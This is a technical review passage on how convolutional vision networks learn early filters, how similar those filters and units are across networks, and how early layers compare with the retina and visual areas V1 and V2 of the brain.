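Since 2022, several groups have followed individual units during training. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) trained an 18-layer residual network on photographs of places and used an image–text model to match each unit with a word. After one epoch, even units in the last group of convolutional layers responded to lines, patterns and textures. Units for objects and scenes appeared later. Of the three units the researchers tracked closely, two kept the same meaning for the last 30 of about 40 epochs. Simple features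 can therefore come first in deep layers as well as in layers near the input. However, words such as "zigzagged" are too broad to distinguish most early-vision families.

*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (2022) describes a similar method for VGG-16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt. It tests whether a unit's changes matter by reversing them and measuring the loss of accuracy. Some units became more specialized as training continued.

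Networks do not always develop steadily toward their final state. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that units in a 50-layer residual network became much more selective for particular ImageNet categories in the first epoch. This selectivity then dropped within three to five epochs in all but the last group of layers studied. *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (Schneider and Prabhushankar, 2023) reports that, in residual and VGG networks, the error in reconstructing an image from a layer's output stayed nearly constant at first, then fell, then rose.

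The most detailed record of individual features comes from a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. At many checkpoints, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer to represent the layer's activity as a sum of a few learned features. They then looked for the same features in other layers and at other checkpoints by comparing which images activated them.

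Features in the deeper layers stabilized earlier and more strongly than those in the shallow layers, the opposite of the order in convolutional networks. When features moved between layers, they usually moved toward the input, mostly early in training. But Järve and colleagues studied only the class token, a separate set of numbers that the network uses to summarize the whole image. They left the patches, where local features such as edges may mainly appear, for future work. They also did not repeat the training with different random starting weights.

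None of these studies shows when families such as curve or high-low frequency detectors form. The sparse autoencoders in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* cover the same early layers as the 2020 catalogue, but Gorton trained them on the finished network.

### Whether later features need early ones first

In the trained InceptionV1, curve units depend on line units, which depend on Gabor units, but this does not mean that Gabor units formed first, then line units, then curve units. The layers could have developed together, with a rough line unit improving as the Gabor units below it became sharper.

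Networks don't always need trained early filters to learn well. Chowers and Weiss's VGG networks did so with random ones. Trained early filters matter more in some designs, such as Yosinski and colleagues' ImageNet network, but their experiment compared finished networks and did not measure when later features formed.

The blur experiments do not settle the question either, because blur changes the input to every layer. The damage to the middle layers could come from missing detail in the images, poor filters below them, or both. A more direct test would start one copy of InceptionV1 with trained conv2d0 filters and another with random ones, then compare when line and curve units appear. If later features depend on early ones forming first, they should appear sooner in the first copy. Keeping conv2d0 random for different lengths of time would show whether delaying the early filters also delays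 the curve units.

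## How similar the filters are across many networks, 2015–2026

When the OpenAI team proposed in 2020 that similar features and circuits form in different networks, they had compared only a few networks, mostly by eye. Other researchers have quantified the similarity, in one case across more than a billion filters, but they measured different things. Two networks can be similar in the shapes of their filters, the patterns their units respond to, or the way their circuits build those units. Similar filter shapes do not guarantee similar units. A 3 × 3 filter that compares left with right detects a vertical edge if its input channel carries brightness, but a change of texture if its input channel responds to fur.

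### Matching units between retrained networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared individual units across four networks they had trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four had the same design, which was like AlexNet but without the split between two GPUs. Each classified just under 59% of the validation photographs correctly.

A unit's position in the list means nothing across copies, because shuffling the units of a layer along with their outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore compared responses. For unit i in one copy and unit j in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

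r = E[(aᵢ − μᵢ)(bⱼ − μⱼ)] / (σᵢσⱼ),

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the two responses at the same position of the same photograph, μ and σ are each unit's average and standard deviation, and E is the average over the validation set. A unit that always outputs twice as much as another has a correlation of 1 with it, so overall strength does not matter.

| Layer | Units | Share with a partner above 0.5 in the other copy |
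|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

The threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.5 means that one unit accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3. Ranking that layer's pairs by mutual information instead gave seven of the same eight best pairs, so the choice of correlation probably did not distort the result much.

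A unit with no match in another network can still belong to a family that both networks have. For example, two Gabor units can have the same orientation and frequency but differ in phase by a quarter of a cycle. As stripes drift past, the units output max(0, cos φ) and max(0, sin φ), whose correlation over a full cycle is −0.15. If the phases differ by an eighth of a cycle, the correlation is 0.59. One network could therefore have many vertical edge units but none that matches a particular vertical edge unit in another network. Also, if one network covers a range of patterns with six units and the other with five, a one-to-one pairing leaves one unit unmatched.

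To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one copy from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units predicted one unit with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units gave an error of 0.39, compared with 0.37. The strongest penalty raised the error to about 0.52 in both layers. The team concluded that small groups of units in each copy cover the same range of patterns but divide it up differently. Predictions for layers 3 to 5 were poor even without the penalty, and the team could not explain why.

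This result is stronger evidence that families recur across networks than that individual units do. But Li and colleagues did not sort the units by what they detect, so it is unclear whether the unmatched units in the second layer detected edges, textures or something without a name. All four copies had the same design and training images, so the experiment tested only the effect of the random start.

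### A database of 1.46 billion filters

Gavrikov and Keuper compared filter shapes across a much more varied collection, CNN Filter DB. It contains 647 public networks for 11 tasks, trained on 71 datasets that range from everyday photographs to medical scans and astronomy. More than half (355) are ImageNet classifiers. They counted the nine weights between one input channel and one output channel as a separate filter, so a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels contributes 4,096. The total is 1,464,797,156 filters from 21,436 layers.

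The comparison has four steps:

1. Divide each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape matters.
2. Find the principal components of the filters. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so nine components describe it completely.
3. Write each filter as the average filter plus a mixture of the components, f = m + Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is a component and cᵢ is its coefficient.
4. For each group of filters, sort the values of each coefficient into a histogram with 70 bins, and compare the histograms of two groups.

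The shift between groups P and Q is

D(P, Q) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₓ [Pᵢ(x) − Qᵢ(x)] ln[Pᵢ(x) / Qᵢ(x)],

where Pᵢ(x) and Qᵢ(x) are the shares of each group's filters in bin x for component i, and wᵢ is the share of the variance that the component explains. The inner sum is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero for identical histograms and has no upper limit.

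For example, with two bins, if group P has half its filters in each and group Q has 60% in one and 40% in the other, the inner sum is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04. A value of 0.0005 corresponds to moving about 1% of the filters from one bin to the other, starting from an even split, and 0.9 to moving about 40%.

### Retraining, tasks and image types

Gavrikov and Keuper trained several small networks on CIFAR-10 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The shift between runs stayed below 0.00053 for ResNet-9, a nine-layer residual network, and below 0.026 for MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. Gavrikov and Keuper suggested that residual networks have a smoother loss, with fewer solutions for training to settle into.

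Chance may explain much of the difference between the two networks. MobileNetV2 has about 7,000 filters of this size because most of its layers have only one filter per channel. Two random samples of 7,000 from the same distribution, sorted into 70 bins, would differ by about 0.02 on this measure. ResNet-9 has far more filters, so its histograms are much less noisy.

Networks for classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and object detection had similar filter distributions, partly because segmentation and detection networks usually contain a classifier's layers. The clearest outliers were discriminators, networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones. Their filters were distributed almost like random starting weights. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022), an earlier version with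 391 networks, had reported larger shifts between tasks, even for related designs trained on the same data. The larger collection did not support that conclusion.

Shifts between most types of training image were also small, and within the family of residual classifiers they were negligible for all types. Networks trained on computer-generated fractals differed somewhat from the rest, mainly in a wider spread along the first component. Some categories had too few networks to judge. Plants, for example, had only one.

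These small shifts are between groups of many networks, and pooling networks can average out their individual differences. Between pairs of individual networks, the average shift along the first component was 0.90, more than a thousand times the largest overall shift between runs of ResNet-9. The database therefore supports the claim that no task or image type has its own distinctive set of shapes, but not that any two networks have the same mix of them.

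### Degenerate filters in oversized networks

Some of the differences come from filters that do little or nothing. Gavrikov and Keuper measured the share of filters in a layer whose weights are all close to zero, and the variety of shapes in the layer, using the entropy

H = −Σᵢ wᵢ log₁₀ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of that layer's variance along component i. If all the filters are scaled copies of one pattern, H is 0. If all nine components are equally strong, as in random filters, H is 0.95. The average over all layers was 0.69, and it fell from about 0.75 near the input to 0.5 in the deepest layers.

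Large networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 had many more near-zero filters than ImageNet classifiers. Entropy in the CIFAR-10 networks' deep layers approached zero, so these layers contained little more than one pattern at different strengths. Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image had more varied filters and almost no near-zero ones in their deeper layers.

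Gavrikov and Keuper attributed most of the shifts between networks to such degenerate layers. Medical networks, which stood out from the other image types, had an extremely large number of near-zero filters. But when they removed the degenerate layers from the analysis, they found no clear relationship between degeneration and the size of the shifts. They thought this might be because they lacked a well-founded threshold for calling a layer degenerate, so degeneration remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

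### Why first layers can look both consistent and varied

Gavrikov and Keuper divided each classifier into ten parts from input to output and compared the same part across networks. The first and last parts varied most, while in object detectors only the first part varied much. This is surprising because most researchers since 2014 had expected the early layers to be the most alike, and because Chowers and Weiss found that energy profiles for the first layer correlated at 0.8 or more even between different designs.

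Both results can be true because an energy profile records the average squared response of a layer's filters to each component, while D compares the whole distribution of coefficients. For example, the two-pixel filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same energy profile as the pair (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). But the coefficients for average brightness are 0.71 and 0.71 in the first pair and 1 and 0 in the second, so their histograms do not overlap.

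The two measures also treat weak filters differently. A filter with tiny weights contributes almost nothing to an energy profile, but Gavrikov and Keuper's rescaling gives it as much influence as the strongest filter in the layer, so noise left over from the random starting weights can affect the result. Their method also separates the color channels, while an energy profile keeps each filter's red, green and blue weights together.

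The studies also compared different kinds of networks. Chowers and Weiss compared designs trained on the same images with first-layer filters of the same size, whereas CNN Filter DB mixes training sets, image sizes and training methods. The database includes only 3 × 3 filters, so for a network whose first layer has 7 × 7 filters, such as InceptionV1, its earliest filters come from a later layer. Early layers also have few filters. A first layer with 64 units and three color channels has only 192, one for each pair of unit and channel. That is too few to fill 70 bins reliably, so chance alone makes the histograms of two such layers differ. Chance cannot explain the variation in the last layers, which usually have many more filters.

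The database is therefore compatible with the evidence that first layers respond to similar frequencies. Networks with similar overall sensitivities may still distribute those sensitivities differently among their filters.

### Depthwise filters at every depth

In an ordinary convolutional layer, each unit has a separate grid of weights for every input channel, which makes it hard to separate spatial patterns from combinations of channels. In a depthwise-separable network, a depthwise convolution applies one spatial filter to each channel, and a 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels. Each spatial filter can therefore be examined as a picture, even deep in the network. With C input and C output channels and k × k filters, an ordinary layer has k²C² weights, but a separable one has k²C + C². For 7 × 7 filters and 96 channels, that is 451,584 weights compared with 13,920.

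Zahra Babaiee and colleagues grouped millions of these filters by shape in 2024. They placed more than 90% of the filters in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, and more than 95% of those in its successor, ConvNeXt V2, into a few clusters. The clusters resembled a Gaussian blob, the difference between two Gaussians of different widths, or a derivative of either. The horizontal derivative of a Gaussian is

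gₓ(x, y) = −(x/σ²) g(x, y),

where g is the Gaussian and σ its width. It is positive on one side and negative on the other, which makes it an edge filter. The difference of two Gaussians has a center and an opposing surround.

These shapes appeared at every depth. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) proposed that depthwise filters remain general throughout a network instead of becoming specific to the training categories. When they moved filters between networks trained on different datasets and froze them, the receiving networks still performed well. Filters from larger, more accurate networks worked better.

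This is compatible with the older finding that deep layers become specific to their task. In a depthwise network, the 1 × 1 convolutions determine what each channel represents, and they can become specialized while the spatial filters stay simple. The same blurring filter can smooth the output of a unit that detects edges or one that detects dogs' heads.

### Eight master key filters

Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, looked for the smallest set of shapes that could replace the learned ones. They trained an autoencoder to compress each 7 × 7 filter into a single number and rebuild the filter from it. Evenly spaced values of that number gave them 50 candidate shapes. They then replaced each learned filter f with the closest match of the form

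af′ + b,

where f′ is a candidate, a sets its strength and sign, and b adds the same constant to all 49 weights. Starting from all 50 candidates in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, they repeatedly removed the one whose loss reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until about eight remained. They added new candidates similar to the best ten and repeated the search, which produced the eight "master key" filters.

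| Network | Learned filters | Original accuracy | 50 evenly spaced candidates | 10 evenly spaced candidates | Eight master keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 81.3% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

None of the networks were trained further after the replacement. Eight random filters gave an accuracy of 1% or less, so the particular shapes matter. HorNet, which has a different design from the one used in the search, lost only about five percentage points, which is good evidence that the shapes are not specific to ConvNeXt. However, "eight filters" slightly overstates the simplicity, because each filter keeps its own a and b, and b can turn a filter that ignores uniform regions into one that responds to them.

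### Idealized filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny

The eight shapes look like filters from scale-space theory, which studies how an image changes as it is increasingly blurred. The theory's assumptions, such as treating all positions and directions alike, lead to Gaussians and their derivatives as the natural filters for the first stage of a visual system. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) tested how well formulas from this theory could replace the master keys.

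The researchers modeled four of the filters as fine-scale differences between neighboring pixels, shifted about half a pixel up, down, left or right. Two more were centered horizontal and vertical derivatives, one was a sharpening filter, and one was a Gaussian blob. They tried six ways to choose the widths. The best one matched each width to how far the learned filter's weights spread from its center, giving less importance to stray weights near the border.

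| Spatial filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned with the rest of the network | 82.79% |
| Eight master keys, fixed during training | 82.70% |
| Eight idealized filters, fixed during training | 82.55% |
| Eight idealized filters with trainable widths | 82.61% |
| Eight idealized filters swapped into the finished network | 65.70% |

The first four results are averages of three runs. With fixed idealized filters, the network lost only a quarter of a percentage point, so it can work almost as well without learning its own spatial filters. But the rest of the network could adapt to the fixed filters during training. The setup also depended on earlier networks, because the researchers assigned a filter type to each channel by examining a fully trained copy and initialized the other weights from a network that had already learned to fill in missing parts of images.

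The last row is a stricter test of how closely the formulas match what the network learned, because nothing else could adjust. Accuracy dropped by 17 percentage points. The formulas thus capture the general shapes well but leave out details that the finished network depends on.

The eight types were far from equally common. Of the 6,624 filters, Lindeberg and colleagues assigned 4,176, or 63%, to the Gaussian blob and 915 to the sharpening filter. Only 23% were derivatives of any kind, and these were all close to horizontal or vertical. The network can detect other angles by combining the two, because the derivative in direction θ is

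g_θ = cos θ gₓ + sin θ gᵧ.

The derivative at 45° is 0.71 times the sum of the horizontal and vertical derivatives. In practice the combination is only approximate, because each depthwise filter acts on a different channel. Still, a family of edge units at many angles does not need a separate spatial filter for each angle.

These results provide little evidence about the Gabor and color-contrast units of a first layer. ConvNeXt V2 begins with an ordinary convolution with a stride of 4, and the master keys come from the depthwise layers after it, which take learned features as input rather than pixels.

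### A brightness-only teacher

The mix of filter shapes a network learns can change with its training data, as Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found in *The Shape of Events*. They used data from an event camera, which records a signal only where brightness changes, so the data contains no color. Earlier researchers had created a version of ImageNet by pointing such a camera at photographs on a monitor.

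Kihara and colleagues used a 34-layer residual network trained on the event data as a teacher. They trained student networks of the same design on ordinary color photographs to reproduce the teacher's predictions. One student learned only from these predictions, and another from a mixture of the predictions and the true labels. To describe the first-layer filters, they measured the correlation between the weights for different color channels and between neighboring weights. A filter with the same weights for red, green and blue has a color-channel correlation of 1 and ignores color.

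| Network | Accuracy on color photographs | Correlation between color channels | Correlation between neighboring weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.9% | 0.549 | 0.391 |
| Labels and teacher's predictions | 69.7% | 0.544 | 0.398 |
| Teacher's predictions only | 53.5% | 0.747 | 0.575 |

The student trained only on the teacher's predictions still had Gabor-like, color-opponent and single-color filters, but its filters were smoother and generally less selective for color. Its early responses also changed much less when Kihara and colleagues rotated the hues of a photograph. They did not count the filters of each type, so it is unclear whether the student had fewer color units or units with weaker color preferences.

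A network can become less dependent on color without a visible change in its first layer. The student trained on both signals had an almost ordinary first layer, but it classified 64.6% of grayscale photographs correctly, compared with 62.5% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network did better on color photographs.

The cause of the shift is not fully certain, because the student trained only on predictions also had milder random distortions in its training images. Kihara and colleagues argued that milder distortions alone would not produce smooth edge filters, but the correlations do not include a student trained the same way on an ordinary color teacher's predictions, which would have tested this directly.

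The researchers also compared the networks' weights layer by layer, matching each filter to the most similar one in another network. In the first layer, the average cosine similarity was between 0.53 and 0.58 for every pair of networks. In the next group of layers, it was 0.161 for the two students of the event teacher and between 0.135 and 0.144 for other pairs. The researchers concluded that the event teacher had its main effect in these layers. This is weak evidence, because the weights in these layers are listed by input unit, and the order of those units is arbitrary. Two networks that compute the same thing can have low similarity unless someone first matches the units in the layer below.

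### From similar shapes to similar circuits

Similarity in filter shape is the best established of the three kinds of similarity. Networks trained on different tasks and images share a limited range of spatial patterns, and in depthwise networks a few blurs, differences and derivatives account for most of them. Networks still differ in how often each shape occurs.

The evidence that different networks learn similar units is good for the first layer and weaker for deeper ones. Most first-layer units in Li and colleagues' networks had a counterpart in another network, and small groups of units matched more closely than single units. Networks of different designs are harder to compare because their layers do not correspond. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a solution in which a single sparse autoencoder learns one set of features for the activity of several vision models. The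 shared features include low-level ones, such as colors and textures. However, each feature is a direction in a model's activity, so two models can share it even if neither has a single unit for it.

Similar circuits are established only for a few cases, such as the high-low frequency detectors that the OpenAI team traced to the same two factors in several networks. Filter statistics cannot fill the gap, because they record the shape of each connection but not which units it joins. A direct test would match the units of two networks by their responses and then check whether

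W_A(i → j) ≈ W_B(i′ → j′),

where W_A and W_B are the weights in the two networks, and i′ and j′ are the partners of units i and j. Even between retrained copies of AlexNet, this test could cover only part of the wiring. If having a partner in one layer is independent of having one in the next, about 52% of the connections between the first two layers join units that both have partners (0.83 × 0.63). Between the second and third layers, the figure is 23%. Comparing more of the wiring would require matching groups of units or learned features instead of single units.

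## Comparisons with the retina, V1 and V2

Researchers have compared the early layers of classifiers with the visual system in several ways. They can check whether single units have receptive fields or tuning curves similar to those of cells. They can use a layer's output to predict how recorded cells respond to new images. Or they can check whether a layer has the same mix of properties as a brain area, such as the same share of sharply tuned units.

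These tests can give different results. If every filter in a layer were a perfect vertical Gabor filter, each unit would look like a simple cell, but the layer would lack V1's range of orientations. A layer of random filters might have no units that look like cells, yet a weighted sum of its outputs could still predict a cell's responses fairly well.

### A narrow layer like the optic nerve

*A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) produced both the round receptive fields of the retina and the oriented ones of V1 in a single network trained to name objects. It did this by narrowing an early layer to mimic the optic nerve, which has a limited number of fibers.

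Lindsey and colleagues modeled the retina with two convolutional layers and the cortex with up to four more. The first retinal layer has 32 units, and the second has 1, 2, 4 or 32. They trained ten copies of each design on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. Harris and colleagues later adapted the network to study color opponency.

Most of the second layer's receptive fields were oriented when it had 32 units. With four or fewer units, its fields had a center and an opposing surround, and mostly oriented fields did not appear until the third layer. Lindsey and colleagues measured how oriented each unit's field was by finding the bar that excited the unit most and dividing that response by its strongest response to a bar at right angles. A perfectly round field would give a ratio of 1.

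| Receptive fields, with one unit in the narrow layer | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Narrow layer | 1.56 |
| Next layer | 3.05 |
| Layer after that | 2.57 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 1.97 |

A small example suggests why a narrow layer favors round filters:

```
   round filter        vertical-edge filter
  -1  -1  -1             -1   0   1
  -1   8  -1             -1   0   1
  -1  -1  -1             -1   0   1
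```

When centered on the first bright pixel of an edge between pixels of 20 and 200, the round filter gives 540 whether the edge is vertical, horizontal or diagonal. The oriented filter gives 540 for the vertical edge and 0 for the horizontal one. In a network that begins with a single filter, as Bertoni and colleagues' did, an oriented filter would make every later layer miss edges at other angles. The round filter responds to edges at all these angles, and the next layer has enough units for different units to detect different angles.

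In the trained networks, oriented units took their input mainly from center-surround units lined up along the preferred edge, much as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for simple cells. When Lindsey and colleagues put two narrow layers in a row to represent the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, both developed center-surround receptive fields. Oriented units appeared only where the number of units increased again.

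In another version, each position in the retinal layers could learn its own filters. Center-surround fields still formed in two groups, one that responded most to light centers and one to dark centers, as in real retinas. The fields therefore depended on the limit on total outputs, not on the number of filter types.

The comparison with the optic nerve is loose, however, because even with one unit, the narrow layer has as many outputs as the image has pixels. It is narrow only relative to the layers around it. InceptionV1 has 64 units in its first layer and no narrow stage before them, which is consistent with many of its first-layer filters being oriented.

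When the "cortex" had fewer layers, the output of the retinal layers was less linear and already separated the image categories better. Lindsey and colleagues suggested that this could explain why the most common output cells in the mouse retina seem to detect overhead predators, while the most common ones in primates transmit the image more faithfully.

### Predicting cells in macaque V1

For *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), Cadena, Denfield and colleagues showed two awake macaques 1,450 photographs and a set of synthetic textures, each for 60 milliseconds, and recorded 262 cells in V1. They kept the 166 cells whose responses depended reliably on the image.

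They then ran the same images through VGG-19, trained on ImageNet, and predicted each cell's firing rate from one layer at a time:

r(x) = exp(w · Φ(x) + b),

where Φ(x) is the layer's output for image x, and w and b are weights fitted to that cell. A penalty kept most of the weights near zero. The score was the fraction of explainable variance explained,

FEV = 1 − (prediction error − noise) / (total variance − noise),

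where the error is the average squared error and the noise is the variance between repeated presentations of the same image. If a cell's total variance is 10, its noise is 6 and the prediction error is 8, the score is 1 − 2/4, or 50%.

| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per cell, followed by a nonlinear step | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| Gabor filters with energy-model terms | 45.6% |
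| Three-layer convolutional network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth of 16 convolutional layers | 51.6% |

The best layer of VGG-19 scored six percentage points higher than the Gabor model, previously the leading model for this kind of prediction. Accuracy rose steadily from the first layer to the fifth and then fell.

Receptive field size could explain part of this pattern. Units in the fifth layer cover 24 pixels, or about 0.7° of the visual field at the scale used, which is close to the size of the cells' receptive fields. First-layer units cover only 3 pixels, so Cadena and colleagues repeated the test with larger and smaller images. The best layer shifted toward the one whose receptive fields matched the cells' in size, but the fifth layer at the original scale still scored highest. The fourth layer scored only slightly lower with smaller images, so the exact layer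 number is not firmly established.

The layer whose filters look most like simple cells is therefore not necessarily the best model of V1. Predicting responses to photographs requires several nonlinear steps, and a first-layer unit has only one. In InceptionV1, units with receptive fields of about 24 pixels would fall between conv2d2 and the smallest units of mixed3a, where lines, curves and textures appear, though the two networks differ too much for an exact match.

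Each prediction could draw on 256 units at 100 positions, or 25,600 weights, so the result shows that the layer contains information useful for predicting a V1 cell's responses. It doesn't show that any unit behaves like the cell, or that V1 cells are curve or texture detectors. On average, 20 of the 256 units accounted for 82% of the squared weights.

Cadena and colleagues found that the deeper models' improvement over Gabor filters did not depend on whether a cell was simple or complex, or how sharply it was tuned to orientation. They suggested that the Gabor model lacks something common to most V1 cells, such as divisive normalization, in which the activity of nearby cells scales down a cell's response. Even the best model left almost half of the explainable variance unexplained.

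### Comparing whole populations

In 2021, a group of neuroscientists compared network units with V1 cells without fitting any weights. They treated a layer as a candidate V1, sampled its units at random as an electrode might sample cells, and tested them with the gratings and textures used in earlier macaque experiments. They measured 22 properties, including preferred orientation, tuning width, preferred spatial frequency and receptive field size. They tested 736 candidates, drawn from several layers in each of 13 networks, with four assumed widths for the visual field.

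For each property, they compared the distribution among units with the published distribution among cells. Their measure started from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of cells but only 50% of units have a tuning width below 40°, the distance is at least 0.2. The similarity score was

(1 − D_units,cells) / (1 − D_cells,cells),

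where the lower term allows for the difference expected between two samples of real cells. With distances of 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89.

Some candidates matched several distributions closely. Their units showed surround suppression, in which a pattern outside the receptive field's center weakens the response. Biologists usually attribute this to connections within V1 and feedback from later areas, but these networks had neither. Networks with a more V1-like layer also made object-recognition errors more like people's. But this was a correlation across existing networks, so other differences between them could explain it.

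No candidate matched every property, and all of them scored below a classical model of V1 that researchers had tuned to the biological data. The networks still predicted macaque responses better than Gabor filters in Cadena and colleagues' experiment. Both results can hold because fitted weights can correct for a poor mix of cell properties by selecting and combining the useful units. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) describes a later attempt to improve the match by building biological constraints into the network.

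### Classifiers with a fixed V1 model

Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues also tested V1-like filters by putting them in a classifier and measuring the effect, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They had already found that networks with a layer more like macaque V1 were harder to fool with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image designed to cause errors.

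Networks called VOneNets replace the first layers of a classifier with a fixed model of V1. The model contains Gabor filters with properties drawn from biological data, nonlinear steps for simple and complex cells, and random noise that imitates the variability of real cells. Only the later layers are trained. According to the DiCarlo Lab, which published the code, VOneNets kept high accuracy on ImageNet. On a combined test of adversarial attacks and common image corruptions, they outperformed the unmodified classifiers by 18% and the best methods of the time by 3%.

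The lab also reported that all the components worked together to improve robustness, so the gain is evidence for the whole V1 model, including its noise, and not for Gabor filters alone. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) extended the idea by also simulating processing before the cortex.

In *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (January 2026), Morita and Okuno tested whether fixed Gabor filters help when training images lack variety. They took 8,400 grayscale photographs of ten objects on a turntable, from four distances and five heights. They trained each network on images from one distance and tested it on the other three. The filters had four orientations, and three versions of the front end used different combinations of phase and scale.

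| Network | Average accuracy without Gabor filters | With the three Gabor versions |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.9% | 66.0%, 66.3% and 68.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.4% | 86.4%, 87.6% and 88.9% |
| ResNet18 | 92.1% | 88.2%, 91.1% and 94.4% |

AlexNet improved with every version, but the other two networks showed no significant difference. Morita and Okuno suggested that fixed filters help most when a network has few layers. In support of this, when ResNet18 had Gabor filters, the layer from which a linear classifier could best identify the objects was closer to the input.

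The front end also split each filter's output into positive and negative parts, and the experiment included no other kind of fixed filter. Some of AlexNet's gain could therefore come from the extra processing rather than from the Gabor shape. The images showed only ten objects in a simple darkroom, so the result may not apply to ordinary photographs.

### Natural textures in V2

Experiments with gratings and bars had not revealed a simple difference between V1 and V2. In 2013, Jeremy Freeman, Corey Ziemba and colleagues found one using pairs of synthetic images. One image in each pair reproduced complex statistics of a natural texture, including how the outputs of different oriented filters vary together. The other was noise with the same spatial frequencies and orientations but without those relationships.

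They measured each macaque cell's preference with the index

M = (T − N) / (T + N),

where T and N are its responses to texture and noise. Responses of 12 and 8 give an index of 0.2. Most V2 cells responded more strongly to the textures, while V1 cells generally did not. Brain scans of people showed a similar difference between the two areas. The strength of V2 responses, but not V1 responses, also predicted how well people could detect the natural structure in each texture.

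The mathematics of a single filter helps explain the difference. Averaged over all positions in an image, the square of a linear filter's output is proportional to

Σ |G(f)|² |A(f)|²,

where G(f) is the filter's gain for a wave of frequency and direction f, and A(f) is that wave's amplitude in the image. Phase does not appear in the formula, so a texture and noise with the same amplitudes give the same average. This also holds for the energy model of complex cells, which adds two squared outputs. To respond more to the texture, a cell or unit has to combine the outputs of different filters after a nonlinear step, which requires at least one more stage.

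Classifiers show a similar progression. In the 2021 population comparison, units' preference for textures over noise increased with depth. In 2018, Nasir Laskar, Luis Sanchez Giraldo and Odelia Schwartz found that the first two layers of a trained convolutional network reproduced the difference between V1 and V2. An untrained network with the same architecture was a worse match, which suggests that training contributed to the result. However, Laskar and colleagues selected the subset of units that best fitted the recordings, so their result does not show that a typical second-layer unit behaves like a V2 cell.

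Researchers could use the same index to study the texture families in InceptionV1. A hatch unit should prefer crossing stripes to noise with the same frequencies and orientations, because the stripes have to occur together. A unit that responds to any fine texture might not distinguish the two.

### Untrained networks and human brain scans

Several groups have reported that convolutional networks with random weights match early visual areas about as well as trained ones. A high score might therefore come from the architecture or from simple image filtering rather than from learned features. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, first published April 2026) reports that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one.

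The networks were small, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Leutenegger trained them on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using either backpropagation or one of three more biologically plausible learning rules, with five random starts for each rule. The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) of three people who viewed 720 photographs of objects. fMRI measures blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of cells.

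To compare a network with a brain area, Leutenegger computed how differently each responded to every pair of photographs:

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − r(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the list of responses to photograph i, and r is the correlation between two lists. The score was the rank correlation between the network's differences and the brain's. It is high if pairs of photographs that look similar to the network also produce similar brain activity. Both V1 and V2 were compared with the network's first layer.

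| Area | Untrained | Trained by backpropagation | Difference | Difference after controlling for pixel similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| V2 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.018 |

This was a poor test of learned edge filters. The trained first-layer filters were mostly patches of opposing colors and were barely more Gabor-like than random filters. Leutenegger also averaged each unit's output over the whole photograph, which left 32 numbers per photograph and no information about where anything was.

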